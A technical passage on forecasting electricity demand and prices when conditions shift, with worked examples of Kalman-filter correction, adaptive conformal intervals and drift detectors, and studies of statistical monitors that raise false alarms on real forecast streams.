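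Data centres add demand that varies little with the weather. By February 2026, large loads (a group that includes data centres) totalling 5,728 MW were operating in Texas, according to ERCOT slides from a conference held by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026). DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that Texan demand averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week of 22 August 2026. If all those large loads ran at full power, they would account for about 8% of that average.

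Long-range forecasts have also needed large revisions. In January 2026 NERC forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, according to Utility Dive. That is 69% more growth than in its 2024 assessment, which implies an earlier figure of about 130 GW. New data centres account for most of the projected growth. The ten years have barely begun, so the error in either forecast can't yet be measured. The new figure may still be low, because NERC counts only data centres whose developers have made commitments, as Power Magazine notes.

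Data centres can also stop drawing power from the grid within moments. In February 2025, a transmission fault led data centres in the eastern grid to cut their consumption by 1.8 GW, and another event that month removed 428 MW, according to Utility Dive's report on NERC's 2026 reliability review. Any forecast that included that demand was suddenly 1.8 GW too high after the first event. Refitting a model can't prevent such an error, since nobody can forecast a line fault a day ahead. FERC (2026), the US federal energy regulator, listed large computing loads among the summer's operational challenges.

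### Sudden changes in behaviour

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020. Electricity demand fell as people stayed at home, but weather and calendar data did not reflect the drop. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that standard models performed poorly from the start of the pandemic.

Suppose a model forecasts 60 GW for an ordinary weekday, and demand turns out to be 51 GW, 15% lower. If the model uses only weather and calendar inputs, it will make the same 9 GW error every day until somebody changes it.

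### New market rules

European day-ahead auctions switched from hourly to quarter-hourly prices at the start of October 2025. Suppose the four prices between 8 and 9 on a sunny morning are €110, €90, €70 and €50 per MWh. A forecast that predicted their €80 average exactly would still miss the four prices by €30, €10, €10 and €30, an average error of €20.

Unlike a lockdown, a change in market rules has a date that forecasters know in advance, but on the first day they have no prices from the new auction to learn from. A model that uses the past 28 days of prices will still be using some from the old auction for the first four weeks. A model fitted in October 2026 on two years of prices still has twelve months of hourly prices in its training data. Germany's intraday market had already traded quarter-hours for years, so forecasters there could learn the pattern within each hour from those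 prices.

### Extreme weather

The best-documented errors come from Winter Storm Elliott, which hit the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined eight grid operators, many of which normally aim for a forecast error of about 3% or less. PJM, which serves more than 65 million people, missed that target on only one day between 1 and 23 December. The eight operators forecast peak demand for 23 and 24 December four, three, two and one days ahead, and only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high.

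| Forecast of peak demand | Error |
|---|---|
| Eight operators, 23 December, average of four forecasts each | 11.25% |
| Eight operators, 24 December, average of four forecasts each | 8.51% |
| PJM, 23 December, first forecast, several days ahead | 14% too low |
| PJM, 23 December, forecast in the operating plan | about 7% too low |
| PJM, 24 December, made at 05:45 the day before | 8.6% too low |

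E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* gives the error in the first PJM forecast. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) lists an operating plan forecast of 126,968 MW, and the American Public Power Association reports that demand reached about 136,000 MW. Slides by Sotkiewicz give the error for 24 December.

Part of the error came from the weather forecast. A Texan operations manager said the cold arrived "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast, S&P Global reports. But when some operators reran their demand models with corrected temperatures, the results were still wrong. Most had only three years of history in their models, and one saw temperatures three standard deviations below its usual December lows. The models also forecast low demand for the holiday weekend, but demand didn't fall in that cold.

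Home heating explains why the errors were nearly all in the same direction. In severe cold, heat pumps need help from electric resistance heaters, and a home's hourly demand at −23 °C can be four times what it is at 0 °C. A linear model extends the gentler slope it learned from mild winters. Boosted trees do worse, because below the coldest temperature in their training data they predict the same demand however cold it gets.

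Lost generation contributed more to the emergency than forecast errors did. PJM's demand forecast for 23 December was about 9,000 MW too low, but PJM lost nearly 33,000 MW of generation over 24 hours. Across the region, operators cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand, the largest controlled cut in the history of the eastern grid.

Two utilities that added a margin for forecast error, Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU, had the smallest average errors on 24 December. A manual margin is crude, but it can allow for conditions that are missing from the data.

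### Refitting on a schedule

In scheduled retraining, a forecaster adds the newest data to the training set on a fixed date, fits the model again, checks it on data held back from the fit, and replaces the old version. Some forecasters instead refit when an alarm signals a change.

In their benchmark across grid levels, Hertel and colleagues refitted their models every month, holding back the latest month of data to check each model and training on everything before it. A Transformer (a type of neural network) refitted monthly was more accurate than one trained once a year, both on the demand of a German transmission area and on 200 local feeders. One fit on a single graphics processor took about 12 minutes for the transmission area and about an hour and a half for the feeders, so monthly refitting takes little computing time.

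Forecasters can also give recent data more weight. A common choice halves the weight at a fixed interval:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of 90 days, a 90-day-old reading counts half as much as today's, and a year-old one counts 6% as much.

Suppose new solar panels lower midday demand by 100 MW a year, and a simple model forecasts demand as the average of the past year. Its data are six months old on average, so its forecasts start out 50 MW too high. Without a refit, they are 150 MW too high a year later. Monthly refits keep the error between 50 and about 58 MW. Also weighting the data with the 90-day half-life reduces their average age to 130 days and the starting error to 36 MW.

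With a shorter half-life, a model adapts to changes faster but has less data to learn from. With a 90-day half-life, the weighted readings contain about as much information as 260 equally weighted days. With a 14-day half-life, they contain about as much as 40, so a model fitted in September would have almost no cold days to learn heating demand from. Down-weighting old data would have made the Elliott forecasts worse, since the few comparable cold spells were years old. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting the temperature response on all available years and letting only a few parameters change quickly.

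### Updating the weights every day

Obst and colleagues took this approach to the French lockdown. They started from a generalized additive model, which forecasts demand by adding up curves, one for each factor, such as temperature or hour. A Kalman filter then adjusts the model as new demand figures arrive. The filter uses the prediction-and-update procedure described earlier for lost measurements, but it tracks the model's weights instead of a wind farm's output. In the usual version, the curves stay fixed and the filter changes a multiplier on each one.

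In the lockdown example, take a single multiplier on the whole 60 GW forecast:

1. The multiplier starts at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which makes the forecast uncertain by 1.2 GW. Ordinary day-to-day noise adds another 1.2 GW.
2. Demand comes in at 51 GW, so the error is 9 GW.
3. The filter divides the error in proportion to the two variances. They are equal here, so it attributes 4.5 GW to the multiplier.
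4. The multiplier falls by 4.5/60 = 0.075, to 0.925, and the corrected forecast for the same conditions is 55.5 GW.
5. The filter reduces its uncertainty about the multiplier, then raises it again to allow for further change, and waits for the next figure.

If the added uncertainty restores the standard deviation to 0.02 each time, the error halves with every update, from 9 GW to 4.5, 2.25 and 1.1. A forecaster who allows for less change gets steadier forecasts but learns more slowly. If each update adjusts the multiplier to correct only a tenth of the error, removing 90% of the error takes 22 updates. A day-ahead forecaster also starts correcting a day late, because they issue the forecast for the second day of the lockdown before the first day is over.

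Obst and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues fitting an existing model on the newest data. They could use Italian data to anticipate the change in French behaviour, but only because Italy's lockdown began about a week earlier. Their methods had significantly smaller errors than traditional models during the French lockdown.

### Foundation models and prices in 2025

Foundation models can follow a change without being refitted, because they infer the pattern from the recent history supplied with each forecast. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 barely beat a simple baseline when given one week of demand history, but that one month was almost as good as the maximum of 8,192 hours (about eleven months). A one-month window contains only new data one month after the system changes.

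This approach is weak on rare events. In the German transmission area, Chronos-2 forecast too little demand after the winter holidays and missed the long weekend after Ascension Day. Adding inputs that mark long weekends and school holidays reduced its mean absolute error to 180 MW, but neural networks trained on that area's data still did better.

Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested four foundation models on US day-ahead prices for 2025. The foundation models received the previous 2,048 hours of data. Models that needed fitting learned from earlier years, including CING-LEAR, a regression built for electricity prices, and TFT, a neural network trained from scratch. The covariates were demand, solar output, and gas and other fuel prices. Pan and Ezzat counted the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the year's prices as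 spikes.

| Forecast | MAE, all hours | MAE, ordinary hours | MAE, spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, history only | 4.70 | 4.17 | 9.50 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 4.11 | 3.71 | 7.69 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 | 3.82 | 7.62 |
| Average of CING-LEAR and Chronos-2 with covariates | 3.92 | 3.56 | 7.22 |
| TimesFM 2.5, history only | 4.97 | 4.33 | 10.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 with covariates | 4.98 | 4.51 | 9.23 |
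| TFT | 7.84 | 7.71 | 8.97 |

Covariates reduced Chronos-2's error by 11% in ordinary hours and by 19% during spikes. They made TimesFM 4% worse in ordinary hours but 14% better during spikes, a difference the overall figures don't show. TFT lost the least accuracy during spikes, 16%, but only because it was inaccurate all year. Statistical tests confirmed a benefit from covariates for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, but not for TimesFM or Toto, the fourth foundation model.

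Pan and Ezzat treat price spikes as brief distribution shifts. By their definition, though, a tenth of the hours in any year count as spikes, even if the market never changes. The results show how the models handle extreme prices, but are weaker evidence of whether they can adapt to a lasting change.

The study used two data sets to guard against leakage. If a foundation model saw a public test set during pre-training, its score would partly reflect memory. One data set came from a 2014 forecasting competition, which any of the models could have seen. The other contains prices from 2025, which are newer than the real-world data used to train Chronos-2 and TimesFM. TabPFN-TS was trained on synthetic data. Toto's developers don't disclose the dates of their training data, but its technical documentation is older than the test year.

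On the 2014 data, Toto was the best foundation model but ranked only eighth overall. On the 2025 prices, Toto with covariates had 20% more error than Chronos-2 with covariates. Leakage of the 2014 data into Toto's pre-training could explain this drop, but TiDE and TSMixer, two networks trained from scratch, fell even further. They ranked second and fifth on the 2014 data, yet were less accurate than every foundation model on the 2025 prices. Because they were not pre-trained, their fall shows that differences between the two markets are enough to reorder the models.

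### Combining several forecasts

The most accurate forecast in the study was a plain average of two models. Averaging helps when the models make different errors, because some of the errors cancel out. The correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.79, calculated from the root mean squared errors that Pan and Ezzat report. Even with errors this correlated, the average had 4% less error than the better model.

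When the power system changes, fixed weights for combining models become a problem, so a forecaster can recalculate them from recent results. Each day, the program runs every model and weights each one in inverse proportion to its squared error over perhaps the last seven days.

Suppose a detailed demand model normally misses by 1 GW and a history-only model by 1.5 GW. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. On the first day of the lockdown, the detailed model misses by 9 GW and the history-only model, which uses the latest demand, by 3 GW. The seven-day averages of squared error become 12.4 and 3.2, so the detailed model's weight falls to 0.21. If both errors stay the same for a week, it falls to 0.10, and the combined forecast is 3.6 GW too high.

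A weighted average of forecasts can't be more accurate than the best of them if they all err in the same direction. During Winter Storm Elliott, nearly all the forecasts were too low, and averaging low forecasts with positive weights gives another low forecast.

*A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct a model's forecasts without refitting. The method searches the archive for times with similar recent demand and a similar weather forecast, combines the demand that followed, and mixes the result with the new forecast. It improved forecasts in 90 of 96 comparisons on data from 31 buildings, at horizons of 1 to 18 hours. It could help when a rare situation returns, but only if the archive contains a good match.

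### Intervals that widen after a miss

Adaptive conformal intervals adjust the stated uncertainty and leave the forecast unchanged, unlike the methods above. A conformal interval's width comes from the model's recent errors. For a 90% interval, the program sorts the last 100 absolute errors and uses roughly the 90th smallest as the distance on either side of the forecast. This works as long as tomorrow's errors resemble recent ones.

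Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction in 2021 for cases where they don't. The program adjusts the level α, the share of outcomes that the interval aims to miss, after each result:

new α = α + γ × (target − miss), where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.05, α starts at 0.10. After a miss it falls to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so the next interval is wider, set to contain 94.5% of outcomes. After a hit it rises to 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105, and the interval narrows slightly. One miss lowers α by as much as nine hits raise it, which pulls the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

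That result needs no assumption about the data. Since α can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average miss rate over T forecasts is within 19/T of 10% with these settings. After a year of daily forecasts, the average must be between about 5% and 15%. The misses can still come in clusters, so the guarantee is little help on a particular winter morning.

In the lockdown example, suppose the model's errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 GW, so the interval extends 1.6 GW either side of the forecast. The 9 GW error causes misses on the first two days, and α falls to 0.055 and then 0.010. The two largest recent errors are now the 9 GW misses, and the interval uses one of them, so from the third forecast it extends about 9 GW either side. With a fixed α, the interval would take about ten misses to widen this much.

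A third miss in a row would push α below zero, where the rule gives an interval that contains every possible value, so developers usually cap its width. The interval also stays centred on a forecast that is 9 GW too high, so an operator holds far more reserve than a corrected forecast would require.

### When a data fault looks like a real change

All four methods learn from recorded outcomes, so a false record distorts their forecasts. The table compares the effect of the real fall to 51 GW with that of a faulty feed that reports zero for one day while demand stays at 60 GW. The retraining row assumes a model that learns only the average level of demand.

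| Method | After one day of false zeros | After a real fall to 51 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly refit, 90-day half-life | At most about 0.5 GW too low | 9 GW too high until the refit, then about 7 |
| Kalman filter | 30 GW too low, then the error halves with each update | Less than 0.1 GW too high after seven updates |
| Combination with seven-day weights | Typical error about 8% larger for a week | 3.6 GW too high after a week |
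| Adaptive conformal interval | About a sixth wider, shrinking over nine days | Forecast still 9 GW too high, with a much wider interval from the third day |

The filter follows a real change fastest, but it also does by far the most damage after a data fault, because its correction grows with the size of the error. The conformal rule counts a miss of 60 GW the same as a miss of 2 GW. The combined forecast suffers little because the false zeros make both models look equally bad, so their weights move to one half each. In a refit, months of good data dilute the false day, but a fault that lasted for weeks would stay in the model until somebody removed it from the records.

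A forecaster can make the filter safer by rejecting any reading more than five typical errors from the forecast. In the example, the typical error is 1.7 GW, so the rule rejects both the false zero, which is 35 typical errors away, and the first day of the lockdown, when the 9 GW miss is 5.3 typical errors. But the filter's uncertainty about its multiplier grows each time it skips an update. By the second day, the typical error is 1.9 GW, so the same 9 GW miss is only 4.7 typical errors and the filter accepts it. The rule delays the response to the lockdown by one day, while the filter would keep rejecting false zeros for more than six months.

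False inputs can also make the filter adjust the model wrongly. If a temperature feed freezes during a cold week, demand no longer follows the reported temperature, and the filter reduces the multiplier on the temperature curve. When the feed recovers, the model responds too weakly to real cold until the filter corrects the multiplier. The forecaster has to pause the updates while an input is suspect.

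A data fault can be as large as a real change in demand. If a meter feed for one region drops out and the national total reads 51 GW instead of 60 GW, the demand record looks as it would in a lockdown, and every method in the table responds as if people had changed their behaviour. Generation data can help distinguish a fault from a real change. Generation plus net imports must equal consumption plus grid losses, so if power stations are still producing enough for 60 GW, the demand record is wrong.

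## Can a statistical monitor decide when to correct or replace a forecast?

A monitor can show that a forecast has become worse, but on real forecast errors, the monitors that researchers have tested raise too many false alarms to decide on their own when to correct or replace a forecast. Even a method with a mathematical limit on the chance of a false alarm has this problem, because the limit assumes that the errors arrive in no particular order. An alarm can still be useful if responding to a false one has only minor consequences.

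### What a monitor can track

A monitor can track a forecast's inputs, its errors, or the share of outcomes that fall inside its prediction intervals. The table shows how soon each signal could help a bidder who issues Tuesday's forecast at 11:30 on Monday.

| Signal | When it is available | First delivery day it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Monday 11:30 | Tuesday |
| Errors in Tuesday's early hours | Tuesday 11:30 | Wednesday |
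| Errors for the whole of Tuesday | Wednesday 11:30 | Thursday |
| Interval coverage | After days or weeks | Later still |

Solar forecasters usually have to wait for Wednesday, because there is little sunshine in Tuesday's early hours. A change in coverage takes longest to detect, because each outcome counts only as inside or outside the interval. If the miss rate of a 90% interval doubles from 10% to 20%, a forecaster with one independent result a day needs about 36 days before the expected excess reaches two standard deviations.

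Monitoring the inputs gives the earliest signal, but a change in the inputs doesn't always make the forecast worse. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then tested them on red wines. A monitor that measured how far each wine lay from the training data raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Monitors that tracked the prediction errors took 55 to 156, depending on the model. But the input monitor would have raised the same alarm even if the models had predicted the red wines' ratings perfectly.

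When the monitor did not use the sign of each error, the median delay grew to between 88 and 720 wines. Grid forecasters should therefore keep the sign, since slow changes such as new rooftop panels push demand errors in one direction.

### Two simple detectors

While nothing changes, forecast errors fluctuate around zero, and after a change they become biased, as *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) explains. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small biases until they are large enough to notice. The version in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), written for rainfall warnings, works as follows:

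new sum = max(0, old sum + z − 0.5)

The monitor divides each new forecast error by the usual standard deviation of the errors, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running sum. If a demand forecast is too high by 1.5, 0.2 and 2.1 standard deviations on three consecutive days, the sum goes from 0 to 1.0, 0.7 and then 2.3. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using past data from a period without a change, so that false alarms are as rare as required.

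With a threshold of 5 and independent, normally distributed errors, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 forecasts and detects a lasting bias of one standard deviation after about ten. If each day's error includes half of the previous day's error, false alarms come every few weeks instead of every two and a half years. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes more generally that CUSUM needs strong assumptions about the data before and after a change.

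The other common approach compares recent data with older data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing test (KSWIN) compares the share of recent values below a given level with the share of older values below it, and takes the largest gap across all levels. If 80% of recent errors but only 50% of older ones are below zero, the gap is at least 0.3. *EAMDrift* (2023) uses KSWIN to decide whether to refit a forecasting model before its next forecast.

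In *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), KSWIN found by far the most real changes of the four detectors tested, but it also raised the most false alarms. It performed best on only four of 16 data streams. If it monitors raw demand, it can also raise alarms while the forecasts are still accurate, because the start of the heating season changes the distribution every autumn.

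### Betting against the errors

A conformal test martingale monitors a forecast by betting against the assumption that its errors follow the same pattern as before. It first gives each new error a p-value, which is the share of errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large. If the new error is the largest of 100, its p-value is 0.01. Programs add a little randomness so that ties don't distort the result. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

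The program then bets that the p-values will be small. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each error by:

ε × p^(ε − 1), where ε is between 0 and 1 and sets the type of bet

With ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and the program can't expect to gain. The stake also never becomes negative, which *Betting on Moments* (2026) requires in its definition.

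An alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts, so the threshold is 20 for α = 0.05. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake to 25 and trigger the alarm. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the game is fair, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The forecaster can therefore check after every forecast, for years, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. A CUSUM chart, by contrast, guarantees only a long average time between false alarms.

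The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecast errors often break this condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a model calibrated on mild days and then used during a rare heat spike. Hot days tend to follow one another, so large errors do too. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row should occur by chance once in 10,000 pairs, but in a heat wave the second is likely once the first has occurred.

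The monitor also becomes slower to detect a change after a long period without one. With ε = 0.5, the stake typically falls to about 4 billionths after 100 forecasts without a change, and 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row are then needed to raise it to 20. Vovk and colleagues also describe versions that compare the current stake with its earlier values, so that losses from periods without a change don't count. These versions guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents software that includes a restarting version.

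The monitor can also miss a drastic change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the p-values can stay evenly spread after such a change, in which case the stake doesn't grow and the monitor raises no alarm.

### The guarantee on real forecast streams

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (August 2026), Han and Qu tested whether a statistical monitor could decide when to correct live forecasts. Three foundation models with fixed weights (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) forecast the next 96 steps of five public data streams: electricity use, road traffic, weather measurements and two series of transformer temperatures. A Kalman filter corrected each forecast with a slope and an offset for each step ahead, which it updated after every new outcome.

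The monitor scored each set of 96 errors against the filter's predicted errors and ranked the score among the last 250. It averaged 19 bets, with ε from 0.05 to 0.95, and used a threshold of 20. After an alarm, the stake returned to 1 and the filter learned faster for 50 steps. Han and Qu ran three versions of the system three times on every combination of model and stream, for a total of 135 runs.

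| Test | Runs with at least one alarm | Most to expect if the guarantee held |
|---|---|---|
| Real streams, no added faults | 135 of 135 | about 7 |
| Independent synthetic scores | 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Whole correction loop on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 | 3 |

The first row alone proves little, since real streams do change and some alarms may have been correct. The second row shows that the program works when the errors are independent. The data in the third row contained no change, yet each run raised 33 to 42 alarms. On the real electricity stream, the version with the full response raised 36 to 56 alarms in 816 days, or one every two to three weeks.

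In October, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the false alarms in the third row to the filter's noise estimate, which was still settling. Fixing that estimate reduced the alarms to between one and three runs in 60 on the synthetic data, but all 45 runs on the real streams still raised alarms.

Overlap between forecasts is one cause of false alarms. When a program issues a 96-step forecast at every step, consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one abnormal reading raises 96 scores in a row. In synthetic data with no other fault, this overlap raised the number of runs with alarms from two or three in 60 to 58 or 59.

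A day-ahead bidder issues one forecast a day, so these overlaps don't arise. Han and colleagues imitated this by giving the monitor only one score in 96. Alarms then occurred in 11 of 45 runs instead of all 45, and none of the 11 was on the electricity stream. That rate is still about five times what the guarantee allows. The monitor also had only 1/96 as many chances to raise an alarm, and alarms per score fell by only 42%.

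The errors of the uncorrected foundation models also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, and in 26 of 45 when the monitor used one score in 96. The correction loop is therefore not the only cause, and a forecaster who never updates a model would have the same problem.

Even with a threshold of a million, the monitor still raised alarms in every run. The choice of bet mattered more. A single bet with ε = 0.5 reached the threshold of 20 in 43 of 90 runs, and one with ε = 0.1 did so in only five. But with ε = 0.1 the martingale shrinks at every p-value above 0.077, so it falls toward zero and would probably miss real changes too. Han and Qu also replaced the martingale with e-detectors, a related method built to find changes, which raised alarms in all 135 runs.

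### How repeated alarms made one episode worse

Around step 18,400 of the weather stream, the filter's corrections became unstable. Without the monitor, the squared error, usually below 1, rose to between 8 and 37. The monitor raised an alarm every five to ten steps. Each alarm restarted the 50 steps of faster learning, so the setting that controls the filter's learning speed stayed at eight to ten times its normal value.

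A single extreme error then occurred at step 18,536. For TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at that step was about 9,800 without the monitor and 115,500 with it. The average error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the error grew so large that the program stopped all six runs, although nobody had added any faults to the data.

The most harmful part of the response was a reset that quadrupled the filter's uncertainty about its weights. When Han and Qu used the reset alone, it reproduced all six failures, while the boost to learning speed alone caused none. In the lockdown example, the filter attributed half of each error to its multiplier. After such a reset, it would attribute four fifths, because the multiplier's variance would be four times the noise variance. One false zero in the demand record would then pull the next forecast 48 GW too low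 instead of 30 GW.

Each alarm also switched off the gate's separate rule for isolated outliers for the next 50 steps. At step 18,536 the filter therefore learned from the extreme error as if it were an ordinary one.

### Why limiting outliers helped

The outlier rule shrinks a set of errors when its score is above a limit, and ignores the set when the score is more than three times that limit. Statisticians call this kind of treatment Huber-style, after Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. The rule has no guarantee about false alarms and doesn't need one, because it limits how far any one outcome can move the correction, whether the outcome is real or not.

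Han and Qu added large spikes to 5% of the outcomes that the filter learned from. The table shows how much this increased the squared error of the corrected forecasts.

| Stream | No gate | Outlier rule only | Full gate with alarm response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature, hourly | +332% | +15% | +24% |
| Transformer temperature, 15 minutes | +268% | +63% | +628% |
| Traffic | +373% | +11% | +35% |
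| Electricity | +4% | +1% | −31% |

On the electricity stream, spikes did little harm even without a gate. The full gate's 31% fall in error is measured against its own error on clean data, so it does not show that spikes improve forecasts. A simpler version that always applied the outlier rule, without a martingale, kept the increase in error to at most 5% on every stream.

The rule fails when a fault lasts. When the outcomes froze at one value for a long time, the simple version's squared error rose to between 2.7 and 14.8 times its normal level on the four streams other than weather, because the rule treated the true values that followed as outliers. It also acted on about a third of all steps in clean data, although its limit was meant to catch one in a thousand. A real change in demand looks as unusual as a fault, so a strict limit slows learning when the forecast needs updating.

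These experiments tested one design of filter and gate, in a single configuration, and none of the streams is a national grid series. The main test also revealed all 96 outcomes immediately after each forecast, so on a 15-minute series the filter would know the whole next day's values before issuing its next forecast.

Han and Qu repeated the weather test with the outcomes arriving 96 steps late. The extreme failures disappeared, but the gated filter still had more error than the ungated one with all three models. In the later study, the correction itself made forecasts worse than the untouched foundation model's in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic delays. The median squared error was 34% higher under one realistic schedule and 60% higher under the other. Another published correction method improved all 12 combinations of model and stream outside the weather data, so this result doesn't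 apply to all correction methods.

A correction can still help after a real change. When Han and colleagues added a lasting shift, correction reduced forecast error to between 16% and 73% of its uncorrected level on every stream except weather, where the corrected error was 2 to 323 times the uncorrected error. A reliable trigger would be valuable because the correction reduces accuracy on ordinary days but can recover much more after a shift.

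A monitor that decides when to correct or replace a forecast works best on the uncorrected model's errors. A filter that corrects the forecasts absorbs a lasting shift within 96 steps, so its errors soon look normal again. Han and colleagues found that a detector on the uncorrected model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps of the shift in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the 45 runs without a shift. The same detector on the corrected errors never raised an alarm. Forecasters who correct a model should therefore keep running the original alongside it.

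### Refitting after an alarm

Refitting is a slower response than a live correction, and a false alarm does less harm because the new model usually resembles the old one. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) tested refitting on a growing district heating network in Munich that supplies 11 buildings. The study fitted two sets of eight types of model on data from 2020. It kept one set unchanged until the end of 2024 and refitted the other from scratch on the preceding year of data after every KSWIN alarm. Errors are root mean squared errors, as a percentage of average heat demand.

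| Year | KSWIN alarms | Error, never refitted | Error, refitted after alarms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 19.96% | 19.09% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 26 | 19.55% | 17.62% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 27 | 22.85% | 19.67% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 31 | 20.69% | 16.89% | 18.4% |

The gain from refitting grew as the original training data aged, and it was smallest in the year with the most alarms. This suggests that the newer data helped more than the timing of the alarms. There were 149 alarms in four years, about one every ten days, so refitting every ten days might have done as well, but Spoek and colleagues did not test this. Boosted trees gained most, with one version's error falling from 30.0% to 19.3% over the four years, while two simple neural networks became worse. Chronos-2, which needs no refitting, was more accurate than the refitted models on average every year.

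*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch bank ING, compares refitting forecasting models every month with refitting them when a detector called FEDD signals a change. FEDD summarises a stretch of data in eight statistics, such as its variance, and measures how far these move from a reference period. The models forecast the processor and memory use of eight servers two weeks ahead, giving 16 series over about nine months of 2023.

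The detector cut the number of refits by 50% to 67%. Error fell on seven series, by up to 6.7%, stayed the same on one and rose on eight, by up to 19.2%. On average it rose by just under 1%. The worst results came from a server whose load changed suddenly and briefly. After each alarm the detector pauses until it has enough new data for a fresh reference period, and it missed further changes during that pause. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend refitting on a fixed schedule for series like this and in response to alarms for the rest.

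Halving the number of refits saves a grid forecaster little computing, since refitting the whole set of models in Munich took three minutes. The larger burden is the time someone spends checking each new model before it goes into service, which is why refits at ING waited until the end of the week.

For refits that need planning, Vovk and colleagues propose fixing the date of the next refit in advance and bringing it forward only on strong evidence of a change, with thresholds that keep the probability of an unnecessary early refit below 3%. They also simulated refitting only when an alarm occurred, using data without any change and a target life of one million observations per model. The alarm came before 320,000 observations for a quarter of the models and after 1.56 million for another quarter.

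### What a safe response needs

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm a false one does. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm every 20 days and a real fault occurs every 200 days. Even if the detector catches every fault, only one alarm in 11 is real.

In EnergyBench, limiting Chronos-2 to the past values of the series it forecasts raises its error from 0.18 to 0.56 for wind and from 0.64 to 0.67 for demand. Suppose a real fault would raise either forecast's error to 1 if nobody reacted.

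| Target | Extra error if the alarm is false | Error avoided if it is real | Share of real alarms needed for switching to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.38 | 0.44 | 46% |
| Demand | 0.03 | 0.33 | 8% |

With one real alarm in 11, or 9%, an automatic switch is barely worthwhile for demand forecasts and a bad idea for wind forecasts. A wind forecaster should instead use the alarm to start a check, beginning with the data. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues warn that many missing values can distort a series enough to trigger their detector, and suggest monitoring the gaps separately.

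Any automatic correction needs a limit on its size and duration. Han and colleagues tested a capped response that removed the harmful reset, so a new alarm could not restart the 50 steps of faster learning. It failed in one of 450 runs, compared with 60 for the original response. In 36 runs selected because the correction helped on clean data, the capped version kept 96% of the benefit when the researchers added spikes. It lost accuracy when the false outcomes lasted a long time.

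A mixture of the corrected and uncorrected forecasts can put a number on the worst case. Han and colleagues weight the two by their past squared errors and keep the corrected one within a distance D of the other, where D is the largest error of the uncorrected model in its training data. Over any number of forecasts, the mixture's total squared error exceeds that of the better forecast by at most:

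8 × D² × ln 2, or about 5.5 × D²

For a demand forecast with D = 3 GW, this is about 50 GW². If the squared error on an ordinary day is 1 GW², the worst possible penalty equals about 50 ordinary days of error, however long the system runs. The bound holds only while outcomes stay within D of the uncorrected forecast, so it would not cover the 9 GW errors in the lockdown example. It also measures error against the recorded outcomes, so false records can still shift the weights towards the worse forecast.

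Pausing the correction after an alarm involves a similar trade-off. Han and colleagues tried freezing the filter for 480 steps, which is five days of 15-minute data. The pause keeps corrupted outcomes out of the filter, but if the change is real, the filter can't adapt to it until the pause ends.

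## How should a forecaster be tested and supervised once it is live?

A new forecasting model should run beside the current one on live inputs for several months before anyone acts on its forecasts. A backtest can't replace this trial, because the people running the backtest already know the outcomes, and a foundation model may have learned them in training. Once the new model is in service, its users need a fallback, a person with the authority to switch to it, and a full record of the inputs. EU law probably won't require any of this for an ordinary demand forecast.

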